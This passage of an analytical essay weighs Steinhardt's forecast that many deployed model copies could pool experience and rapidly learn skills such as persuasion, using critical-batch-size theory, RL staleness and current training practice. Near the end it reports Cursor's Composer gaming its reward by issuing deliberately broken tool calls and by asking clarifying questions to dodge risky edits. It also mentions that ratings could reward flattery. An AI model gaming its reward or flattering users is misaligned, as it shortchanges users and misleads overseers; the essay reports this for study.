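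A better measure for Steinhardt's warning would be how much users write. No company publishes this figure, but we can make a rough guess from the message count. If each of ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages answered a user's message of 50 words, users would be writing 200 billion words a day, or about 1,000 human-equivalent years. At 20 words a message, the total would be 400 years. Much of this text would be requests for recipes or help with code, which contain little about how people respond to persuasion.

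## How much parallel experience a single update can use

A million copies gain 2,740 human-equivalent years of learning a day only if pooled updates can use that much experience efficiently at once. Steinhardt expects that they can, writing that "even extreme parallelization should not harm learning efficiency much". Whether he is right depends on the critical batch size, the number of examples per update beyond which adding more gives sharply diminishing returns. He does not estimate this size for conversations with users.

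### Why averaging helps and then stops

The gradient from a single conversation reflects partly what that conversation shares with others and partly its own peculiarities, such as a user in a bad mood. When a server averages many gradients, the peculiarities tend to cancel out and the shared part remains. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations, so averaging 100 times as many cuts it to a tenth.

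But greater accuracy only helps up to a point. A gradient describes how the loss changes close to the current weights, so even a perfect gradient is reliable only for a limited step. Once the average is nearly exact, more examples hardly change the direction of the step and don't make a bigger step safe. To improve further, the model has to take the step, and the copies have to compute new gradients from the new weights.

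McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, the paper that Steinhardt relies on, measure this balance with a ratio called the simple noise scale:

B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, averaged over all the data the examples come from, and |G|² is the sum of its squared entries. Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the gradients of single examples vary around G. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the variances of the individual gradient entries. The ratio therefore compares the noise in one example's gradient with the strength of the signal, G.

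We can calculate the noise scale for the three café bills from the earlier example if we treat them as all the data. At the start, the true gradient is (−3, −2), so |G|² is 9 + 4 = 13. The coffee entries are −4, 0 and −5, and the tea entries are 0, −1 and −5. Each set has a variance of 14/3, so tr(Σ) is about 9.3 and the noise scale is 9.3/13, or about 0.7. Even a single bill is a fair guide at this stage, because both weights are far too low and no bill pushes either down. After 100 updates, one weight is about five cents too low and the other about five cents too high. The bills now push the weights in different directions, and the noise scale has risen to 2.

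The theory also predicts how much one update can reduce the loss. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50% of the reduction that a perfect gradient would. Batches 10 and 100 times that size achieve 91% and 99%.

### The cost of an oversized batch

Over a whole training run, the same reasoning gives two formulas:

S = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

B is the number of examples in each update, and B_crit is the critical batch size. S is the number of updates the model needs to reach a chosen level of performance, and E is the total number of examples it needs. S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of S and E. A developer can approach S_min only with very large batches and E_min only with very small ones. The critical batch size equals E_min / S_min, and the theory predicts that it roughly matches the noise scale averaged over training. Training at exactly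 this batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the critical batch size for some conversational skill is 10,000 conversations.

| Conversations per update | Updates needed (multiple of minimum) | Conversations needed (multiple of minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
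| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 | 101 |

With a million conversations in each update, the model needs 101 times the minimum experience but only about half as many updates as with batches of 10,000. If the minimum number of updates were 1,000, batches of 10,000 would take 2,000 updates and 20 million conversations, while batches of a million would take 1,010 updates and just over a billion conversations. One update on a million conversations therefore takes the model about as far as two successive updates on 10,000 each, so the other 980,000 conversations are almost entirely wasted.

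### Measured critical batch sizes

McCandlish and colleagues tested the formulas by training models on images, text and video games at many batch sizes, choosing the best learning rate for each. They report that critical batch sizes ranged from 20, for a model that compresses and reconstructs pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million, for agents playing the team video game Dota 2. The table shows four tasks between these extremes.

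| Task | Unit | Critical batch size early in training | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | images | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | tokens | 700 | 100,000 |
| Atari games | frames | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one player against one | frames | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |

The critical batch size grows during training because the model first corrects large errors that most examples share, and the remaining errors are subtler and vary more from one example to the next. Harder tasks also have larger critical batch sizes, probably because their examples are more varied.

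The highest figure is the least certain. Full training runs of the five-player version of Dota were too expensive to repeat at many batch sizes, so the paper uses a measured noise scale and, as a lower limit, the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team had chosen. Ten million frames are also far less experience than ten million games, since a frame is a tiny part of a game.

The theory has other weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges. It considers only the best next step, which may not be best over a whole run, and it assumes a well-chosen learning rate. The simple noise scale also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction, which the paper calls unrealistic. In the experiments, it predicted the critical batch size only to within about a factor of ten. The calculation also treats examples as independent, but conversations with users may not be. If half a million people ask about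 the same news story on the same day, their conversations share some of the same peculiarities, and averaging will not remove them.

For language models, the noise scale can be far below the critical batch size. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, which have about one billion and seven billion weights. They took saved versions from various points in training, trained each for another two billion tokens with different batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. The critical batch size was near zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated these values by several orders of magnitude. This may be partly because the theory assumes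 the simple update rule, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

This result supports Steinhardt, because the theory he cites underestimates how well large batches of text work. In a second experiment that also supports him, Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model with batches that grew from 1,024 to 4,096 documents as the critical batch size rose. This model needed 43% fewer updates than one trained with batches of 1,024 throughout, and its final loss was slightly lower. Another model, trained with batches of 4,096 from the beginning, needed 75% fewer updates than the small-batch model, and its final loss was only 0.002 higher.

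Developers already use batches larger than this. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at the Allen Institute for AI in which the batch grew from 1 million to 25 million tokens over about 2 trillion tokens of training.

GPT2030's critical batch size would probably be larger still, mainly because it would have trained on more data. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the trade-off between batch size and number of updates changes with the amount of training data but hardly at all with model size. Earlier research cited by Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data. By that rule, a model trained on 100 times as much text could use batches only ten times as large.

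### Batches of tokens and batches of conversations

Steinhardt calls "batch sizes in the millions" routine without giving a unit, but developers usually count language-model batches in tokens. At 3,000 tokens per conversation, a million tokens is about 333 conversations. The 17 million tokens at which OLMo levelled off equal about 5,600 conversations, and the 25 million in the Allen Institute's run equal about 8,400. Routine practice therefore does not show that a model can use a million conversations efficiently in one update.

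A million copies working at human speed would produce 17 million tokens every two seconds, or about 43,000 batches of that size a day. The developer would have to make about 43,000 updates a day to use all of this output efficiently. Each update has to wait for the previous one to finish, because its gradient depends on the latest weights. More hardware can make each update faster, but the updates still have to run in sequence.

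The right unit also depends on the kind of learning. In text prediction, every token has a right answer and adds to the gradient. When McCandlish and colleagues varied the number and length of the sequences they gave to a small language model, the critical batch size depended mostly on the total number of tokens. In reinforcement learning, a whole conversation may receive a single reward. If a 3,000-token conversation ends in a sale, the reward shows that something worked, but not which tokens made the difference. A thousand such conversations contain 3 million tokens but only 1,000 rewards.

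### Reinforcement learning with large batches

The closest test of Steinhardt's premise for this kind of learning is *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Tencent. The researchers trained an open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote eight responses and an automatic checker marked them. Training then made the responses that scored above their problem's average more likely. The researchers varied the number of problems per update from 64 to 4,096 and raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of that number.

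The learning curves matched for batches of 64 to 1,024 problems per update, or 512 to 8,192 responses. Within that range, the model learned about as much from a given number of responses regardless of batch size, as Steinhardt's premise requires. The curves diverged at 2,048 problems. The table shows what the model needed to reach 77% on two sets of competition problems.

| Problems per update | Responses per update | Updates | Total responses | Hours |
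|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Past the limit, the model needed 1.6 times as many responses. This is a modest increase, but the largest batch was only four times the largest efficient one, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen at 100 times. The figures are also imprecise, because the researchers tested the model only at intervals and don't know exactly when it passed 77%.

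A second experiment used PPO on one of Tencent's own models, with one response per problem in mathematics, science and logic. The curves matched from 256 to 2,048 responses per update and diverged at 4,096, a lower limit than in the first experiment. The two experiments cover few models and tasks, and the answers to those tasks are much easier to check than whether a conversation changed someone's mind. Li and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate for each batch size, so better tuning might extend the efficient range. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems without raising the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the target.

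If conversations with users behaved like the mathematics problems, one conversation from each of a million copies would fill about 120 batches of the largest efficient size. A developer could get much more from those conversations by splitting them into 120 successive updates than by averaging them all into one. In reinforcement learning, however, each update makes the remaining conversations less useful.

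### On-policy data and stale experience

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is its way of choosing what to do. On-policy data is experience produced by the same version of the model that is being trained on it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the basic formula for the gradient works only if the recorded actions come from the policy being improved. After one update, all the existing records come from the previous policy. To collect new ones, the developer has to release the updated model and see how users respond, which took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours each time.

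For example, suppose all million copies tend to open conversations with a joke that users dislike. A first update on 10,000 conversations makes the joke rare. The other 990,000 conversations still contain it, and if the developer uses them for 99 more updates, each update trains against a habit the model has mostly lost. None of the old conversations show how users react to the model's new openings, which might be worse.

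Text prediction is much less vulnerable to this problem, because the next word of a user's message is the right answer whichever version of the model is being trained. A developer could store a day's conversations and train on them in thousands of successive updates, and the model would probably get better at predicting what people say. Steinhardt's premise is fairly strong for this kind of learning from observation. His comparison with con artists, however, depends on practice, in which the model tries something, finds out whether it worked and changes its behaviour, and the premise is weaker for that kind of learning.

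Developers can partly correct for stale data by giving each recorded choice a weight. If the old version chose a word with probability 0.2 and the new version would choose it with probability 0.1, the word counts half as much. The correction becomes less reliable as the versions become less alike, because a few choices that the old version rarely made can receive very large weights. Common algorithms therefore limit how much any one choice can influence the update, but this also limits how much the model can learn from old data.

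Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how outdated the copies' weights can get before training fails without additional corrections. GRPO is the method Tencent used for its mathematics problems. In their experiments, the copies that wrote the responses received new weights only after a fixed number of updates. When there were too many updates between refreshes, or the learning rate was too high, the model improved for a while and then its rewards suddenly collapsed. The highest safe learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes, so the total change the model could safely make before it needed fresh data stayed about the same.

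If this rule holds more widely, a developer can't get around the limits on batch size by cutting a day's stored experience into thousands of small updates. The evidence comes from small models, with one to eight billion weights, and a basic version of the algorithm. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that stale experience can still be useful if developers control the updates properly. It also notes that long responses tend to be the most out of date when they finish, so discarding the oldest data can remove a disproportionate number of hard problems. The same would apply to long conversations, since an attempt to win someone's trust over several weeks would produce its result long after the model that began it had been replaced.

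How many times a day a developer can collect fresh experience therefore matters as much as the number of copies. The next table applies the formula for E to a day's output of 720 billion tokens, or 240 million conversations of 3,000 tokens each. It divides the conversations equally among the day's updates and shows how many of the 2,740 years remain after subtracting the experience that oversized batches waste.

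| Updates a day | Conversations per update | Critical batch of 10,000 | Critical batch of 1 million | Critical batch of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 million | 0.1 years | 11 years | 110 years |
| 12 (every two hours) | 20 million | 1.4 years | 130 years | 910 years |
| 1,440 (every minute) | 167,000 | 155 years | 2,350 years | 2,700 years |

These figures are rough because nobody has measured the critical batch size for persuading people, and a developer could probably make several updates from each round of fresh data. The forecast doesn't settle how much experience would be useful. At Cursor's pace of about 12 rounds a day, it could be anywhere from about a year to several hundred years. Updating every minute would make much more of the experience useful, but most conversations would not finish within a minute, and their outcomes might take days to appear.

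### Whether noisy feedback raises the limit

A defender of the forecast could reply that a critical batch size of 10,000 conversations is far too low for human feedback. People respond to the same message in very different ways, and their reactions depend on much that the model can't observe. This raises tr(Σ), the noise in the formula, and may lower |G|², the signal, so the critical batch size goes up. McCandlish and colleagues expected larger critical batch sizes for tasks where rewards are rare or come late, and both are true of many attempts to change someone's mind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that training on users' reactions to a coding agent requires large batches even when the data is on-policy.

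The Dota results support this reply. The noise scale for Dota was roughly a thousand times that for Atari games, but training a Dota agent took far less than a thousand times as many updates. McCandlish and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the extra computing needed for more powerful models may be able to run in parallel. If manipulation resembles Dota in this respect, a million copies would be well suited to learning it.

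I think the reply succeeds in showing that a million conversations might not be too many for one update. But it also makes each conversation less valuable. The minimum experience that a model needs is the critical batch size multiplied by the minimum number of updates:

E_min = B_crit × S_min

Suppose a skill takes at least 1,000 updates to learn. With a critical batch size of 10,000 conversations, the model needs at least 10 million conversations. If noisier feedback raises the critical batch size to a million and leaves the minimum number of updates unchanged, the model needs at least a billion. Large batches would then waste little experience, but most of that experience would serve only to average out noise. The model would need 100 times as many human-equivalent years to reach the same skill level.

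Larger batches also don't reduce errors that are in the same direction in every conversation. If users give better ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, averaging a million ratings only produces a more precise estimate of how to flatter people.

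## Whether a year of experience amounts to a year of learning

Steinhardt's fourth premise is that a large amount of experience produces skill. Human-equivalent years are only a measure of word count, so they can't be used to test this premise. A model could learn less from a year of experience than a person would, because models usually learn less from each example and copies often repeat one another's experience. Also, some lessons make sense only after earlier ones, and some outcomes take months to appear.

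### Sample efficiency

A learner's sample efficiency is the amount of skill it gains from a given amount of text or practice. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that children hear at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. Even open-source language models routinely train on trillions. These totals exaggerate the gap in sample efficiency, because the models also learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages. It is fairer to compare how much data each needs to learn the same skill.

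*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracked how well two small, older language models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The smaller model's accuracy rose from chance to 74%, and the larger one's reached 80%. Training took about 300 billion tokens, or 230 billion words, 2,300 times the 100 million words a child has typically heard by age 13.

In Steinhardt's unit, that child's 100 million words come to half a human-equivalent year, and the models' training text comes to 1,140 years. A million copies running at human speed would process about 550 billion words a day. If GPT2030 learned as inefficiently as these two models, it would learn about as much from a day of that text as two or three children learn from 13 years of listening. As the paper stresses, the comparison is only illustrative, because children also see and touch what people are talking about. The two models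 also started with random weights, while GPT2030 would already know a great deal.

Frank's results suggest one reason for the gap. He compared the vocabularies of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months with those of small models that he trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The children learned more and more from each additional word they heard. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. The models did not speed up in this way. Each doubling of their data removed about the same share of their remaining avoidable error. Frank suggests that children partly learn how to learn, by using the words they know to work out new ones, though his evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment on the children.

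Text alone may also be a poor substitute for a child's experience. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained language models on transcripts of what individual children heard. With more text, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

Models still need a lot of practice after pre-training. *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that a student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a model in reinforcement learning makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each problem. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. By the essay's estimate, self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 previous years of physical experience.

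The essay also disputes some common explanations for the gap. Evolution cannot have stored the equivalent of a trained model in the human genome, which holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Sight and hearing do not seem to explain the gap either, since blind and deaf people are as generally intelligent as everyone else. Larger models do learn more from each token, but under the Chinchilla scaling law even an infinitely large one would need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss. Evolution could, however, have given people a better way of learning without storing any knowledge, which weakens the point about genes but would still leave current models behind.

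Models learn much faster when they do not have to change their weights. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before acting, on 12 video games whose rules the players had to discover. The models typically needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, while game-playing systems that learned by adjusting their weights needed orders of magnitude more. People still solved 75% of the levels, compared with 65% for the best reasoning model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on another set of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These games have fixed rules and clear goals, which dealings with people often lack.

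However, this fast learning stays in the copy's context. Steinhardt's pooled updates have to change the model's weights, and this kind of learning is much less efficient than human learning.

### The information in one score

A model learns especially little from its experience when it is told only whether it succeeded. We can measure this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can gain at most 16 bits from each token early in pre-training, and about 3 bits for most of pre-training. At 3 bits per token, a 3,000-token conversation could supply about 9,000 bits, while a single success-or-failure score for the whole conversation supplies at most one bit.

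It supplies even less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a score is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The table applies this to a million conversations. The last column gives the amount of pre-training text that would supply as much information, at 3 bits per token.

| Success rate | Bits per score | Bits from a million scores | Equivalent text |
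|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000,000 | 333,000 tokens |
| 10% | 0.47 | 470,000 | 156,000 tokens |
| 1% | 0.08 | 81,000 | 27,000 tokens |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 11,000 | 3,800 tokens |

At a success rate of 1%, the scores from a million conversations carry no more information than the text of nine.

Reinforcement learning nevertheless works well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that it often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand updates, and that strong gains sometimes appear within ten updates. The essay speculates that this is because the few bits in a score are all about the result the developer wants, while most of the bits in pre-training are about which word comes next, and few of those words affect whether the task succeeds.

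For example, a sales model may already ask customers about their needs, but only in some conversations. A few thousand results could be enough to show that asking leads to more sales, and the model would not have to learn how to ask. By the same reasoning, scores alone could not teach a model a language it had never encountered. The essay adds that gains from reinforcement learning do not spread far beyond the rewarded task. The shortage of information is therefore a serious obstacle to learning a new skill, but a much smaller one to improving an existing skill.

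### Redundancy

If 10,000 people ask for help with the same tax form, the copies mostly learn the same thing 10,000 times. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes this argument about copies working as consultants. The first 1,000 would each learn a great deal on the job, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the first 999,999 had missed, and he suspects that the gains may follow a power law in the number of deployed copies.

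Under a power law, the skill that N copies gain in a day would be

gain = c × Nᵃ

where c is what one copy would gain alone. The exponent a is 1 if every copy adds as much as the first, and lower if their experience overlaps. Nobody has measured it for deployed models, so the exponents below are purely illustrative. The gains are multiples of what one copy would gain.

| Exponent | Gain from 1,000 copies | Gain from 1 million copies |
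|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 250 | 63,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If learning grew with the number of copies raised to the power of 0.3, a million copies would gain 63 days' worth of learning in a day instead of 2,740 years' worth. The millionth copy would add less than a hundredth of what the thousandth added.

The usual reply is that many jobs involve a wide variety of rare cases. Suppose a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one patient in 100,000. If 1,000 copies each advise one patient who takes it, there is only a 1% chance that any of them will encounter the reaction. A million copies would encounter it about ten times. In scientific research, even the billionth copy might notice something that no other copy had.

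This reply is convincing where a rare case is very harmful or very valuable. It is less convincing for ordinary office work, where a problem that comes up once in 100,000 conversations will matter in only one of the next 100,000. The developer also has to pick out the rare cases, because averaging would otherwise dilute them.

### The order of lessons

Suppose a developer runs ten identical copies of a model that resembles the mind of an eight-year-old, and each copy spends an hour on a different activity. One reads a book about trucks, another watches a television programme about baking, and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. If the developer then merges what the copies have learned into one model, would it know as much as a model that had done all ten activities in turn?

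A year of experience gathered in parallel by copies of a model would probably amount to a year of learning if the lessons were about trucks, baking and sandcastles. None of these lessons depends on the others, and developers already train models on batches of unrelated examples. The fact that brains cannot merge their experience like this is weak evidence that models can't. Animals cannot split into copies, so evolution had no reason to produce brains that could merge what copies had learned.

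The answer changes if one copy spends the hour on multiplication, another on exponents and another on abstract algebra. The copy studying exponents wastes most of its hour, because it can't yet multiply and can't use what the first copy is learning until the developer merges the copies.

A series of lessons that each build on the last therefore needs a minimum number of updates, however many copies there are. A developer that updates its model 12 times a day, about as often as Cursor can, needs two and a half days to teach a skill made up of 30 such lessons. That is still much faster than most people learn anything difficult, so the need to learn lessons in order does little by itself to weaken Steinhardt's forecast.

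Order also seems to matter little when models learn from text. Frank notes that arranging children's language by age or simplicity does not improve the models that train on it. Order should matter more when a model learns by practice, because a task it always fails gives it no information. The model first has to learn enough from easier tasks to succeed occasionally at harder ones.

### Delay

Suppose a million copies advise people who want to stop smoking, and success means not smoking six months later. The developer must wait six months for its million results. If it then updates the model and repeats the process, it completes two rounds in a year. If the copies started new conversations every day, results would arrive daily after the first six months, but each would still concern advice the model gave half a year earlier. If the 30 lessons each depended on such a result, they would take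 15 years instead of two and a half days.

Having many copies can reduce this problem a little. If 1% of the smokers relapse in the first few days, the developer soon has 10,000 failures to learn from. But advice that prevents an early relapse may not keep someone from smoking for six months.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives a more general version of this argument. He thinks that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that most practice requires slow contact with the real world. Existing text often describes a task without recording how anyone did it. He compares learning a job from such text to learning chess from commentary instead of from games. He also argues that simulations cannot replace this practice, because they would have to include preferences that people reveal only when someone offers them a real choice.

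Reed argues against the idea that AI systems could become superhuman at everything by doing research inside a data centre. His argument partly supports Steinhardt's forecast, because copies working with millions of users would gather the kind of experience Reed considers essential. But they would gather it only as fast as results arrive in the real world. Reed relies mainly on analogies, so he does not establish how often a good simulation or an early sign of success could replace the real outcome.

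### The case for rapid gains

A million copies can also learn things that a single learner would never have time to discover. If the model uses a strategy only once in a million conversations, copies that hold 240 million conversations a day will try it 240 times a day. One copy would take more than 11 years to try it once. If the strategy works, training can make the model use it often.

The copies can also compare variants on similar cases. A developer needs about 40,000 conversations with each version to detect reliably that a new opening raises the success rate from 50% to 51%. A salesperson who spoke to ten customers a day would need 22 years for those 80,000 conversations, and would be unlikely to notice such a small difference. A million copies could each finish one conversation in six minutes, enough for 12 such comparisons. The copies have this advantage over human practice even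 with poor sample efficiency.

One robot's failure can also direct training towards a solution that another robot has already found. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment in which up to 96 robots shared one model while practising physical tasks. People reset each scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of its experience from just before the end of the attempt and searched every robot's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained the shared model more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments.

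With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. On all five tasks, the models from the largest fleets succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials on robots that had not taken part in the training. Each robot practiced for the same amount of time regardless of fleet size, and larger fleets generally did better. This is good evidence that pooled practice can improve skill even when the only feedback is success or failure. It is weaker evidence about a million copies, because 96 is a small number and the robots had first learned from human demonstrations and corrections. Adding another thousand robots also could not improve phone packaging much, since the success rate is already 98.3%.

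Despite his doubts about the millionth consultant, Patel expects merged learning to produce enormous gains eventually. He expects billions of human-like intelligences that can copy and merge everything they learn to exist within a decade or two. He describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could do different jobs across the economy and bring what they learn back to a central "hive mind" model. Such a model could learn from all of these jobs at once, whereas a person has time to master only one or two professions.

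Patel's two claims are compatible because redundancy is mostly a problem within a single job. With the illustrative exponent of 0.3, a million copies in one job learn 63 times as much as one copy. If the developer instead places 1,000 copies in each of 1,000 unrelated jobs, the model would learn many jobs moderately well rather than one extremely well: about 8 times as much as one copy would learn in each job, or nearly 8,000 times as much in total.

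The timing is less favourable to the forecast, since Patel thought in December 2025 that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also doubts that the first company to make progress on it will pull far ahead of the others, because he expects competitors to work out what it did and copy it. The hive mind would also need a reliable way to merge specialised copies.

Poor sample efficiency may not matter much commercially for now. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that an AI developer can afford to train a model that way because it can spread the cost over billions of sessions.

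### Which skills suffer least

A year of experience probably comes closest to a year of learning in programming. A copy can often test its code within seconds, current models already succeed often enough to learn from their scores, and there are many rare bugs worth knowing about. Reed also points out that existing code is a record of the work itself, not just a description of it. But automatic feedback is imperfect. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems.

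Among skills that involve other people, Steinhardt's fourth premise is most plausible for those that get a quick, measurable response, such as writing headlines that people click on. A developer could compare thousands of headlines in a day, and small improvements would add up, so the premise is fairly plausible here.

It is much less plausible that a year of combined experience amounts to a year of learning when the task is running a company or winning someone's trust over several months. The results come late, each step depends on earlier ones, and it is hard to tell from a single success or failure which of hundreds of decisions caused it. A million copies could have many such relationships at once, but none would find out any sooner how a relationship ends.

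## What deployed models learn from their users today

Steinhardt's fifth premise is that someone will train deployed models on their interactions with users, often enough for the copies to keep learning from each other. In late 2026, the developers of the largest chatbots use many of their users' conversations to train later models, but they don't update the weights of a released model. The clearest exception is in programming, where one company has described updating a model several times a day.

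### Fixed weights between releases

Transformer's January 2026 news article *Teaching AI to learn* reports that developers usually freeze a model's weights when they release it, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change the weights. Claude can seem to remember a user because the software around the model stores information from earlier chats in a separate database, which the model can consult.

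Anthropic guarantees this practice to customers who build on its models. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model's identifier never change, and any updated version gets a new identifier. Behaviour can still shift slightly because the company sometimes changes the surrounding software, such as its safety filters or the program that picks each word. Small changes in Claude's answers from one week to the next are therefore not a sign that it is learning.

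Customers have good reason to want this guarantee. A bank that has spent a month testing a model on its own procedures does not want the model to change soon afterward. This preference discourages frequent updates, and Steinhardt's forecast does not mention it.

Elon Musk's company xAI has advertised faster updates. In February 2026, Musk announced that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from real-world use and user feedback, according to *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Basenor. This is weak evidence of pooled updates, because weekly improvements could also come from new instructions or better surrounding software, with the model's weights unchanged.

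### Which conversations train later models

OpenAI may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This default applies even to paid personal accounts, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains. OpenAI trains on data from its business products and API only if the customer opts in, and it does not train on temporary chats. Users who have opted out can still share a conversation unintentionally, because rating one answer with a thumbs up or down allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation.

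In autumn 2025, Anthropic changed its privacy policy on training with consumer chats. It now trains on chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. It may also use conversations that users rate, which it keeps for up to five years. It may use conversations flagged for a safety review too, and these can help train the models that detect misuse. It does not use incognito chats to improve Claude.

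OpenAI doesn't train on its business customers' sessions unless they opt in, though these sessions contain much of the skilled work that a model could learn from. It does train on personal conversations, in which people describe their worries, quarrels and purchases, unless the user opts out. These defaults matter for the argument about manipulation because they make it easier for a developer to obtain material about how people think and react than about how companies do their work.

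In either case, the experience reaches users only through a later model. Until then, a million copies of the current model can all keep making the same mistake.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's model Composer is an agent that writes and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how the company trains it on live use. Each round has five steps:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of the model.
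2. The company collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards.
3. The training program calculates a change to all the weights from those rewards and applies it.
4. The company runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The whole round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day.

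Cursor already trains Composer in simulated coding sessions, and it adds real ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. A simulated user may accept work that a real one would reject, or complain about different things. This gives some support to Steinhardt's view, since it suggests that a model can learn something from real people that it can't learn from simulation.

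Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. Edits by the new version remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3% less time for responses. Cursor does not give the underlying rates, but if these are relative changes and 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied messages, the new figure would be about 9.7%. Such gains are small but could add up over many rounds, though how quickly can't be estimated from a single set of A/B results.

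Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, and the model made no edit when it asked the user a clarifying question. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit gets +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question gets 0. If a difficult edit has a 40% chance of success, its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the model does better by asking. The reward never penalized asking too many questions, and without intervention the model would have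 edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. The model can exploit every part of the system that turns behaviour into rewards, but real users want their work done and will not be satisfied by a high score. This protection depends on users noticing that something is wrong. The argument is therefore convincing for broken tool calls, which leave the user with nothing, but less so for clarifying questions, because a programmer who receives a sensible question has little reason to complain.

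Simulated training has similar problems. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times used no tool except the terminal. The team sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Training on live users refines a model that can already program well. According to the same report, Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on a large body of text that was mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

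Cursor's loop is structured much like what Steinhardt imagined, because each update pools the experience of many copies, but its scale is smaller than he forecast for 2030. A billion tokens is about 3.8 human-equivalent years. If each round used 2 to 10 billion tokens and Cursor completed nearly five rounds a day, Composer would train on roughly 36 to 180 years' worth of interaction a day. Steinhardt's guess for GPT-4, 125 years, falls within that range.

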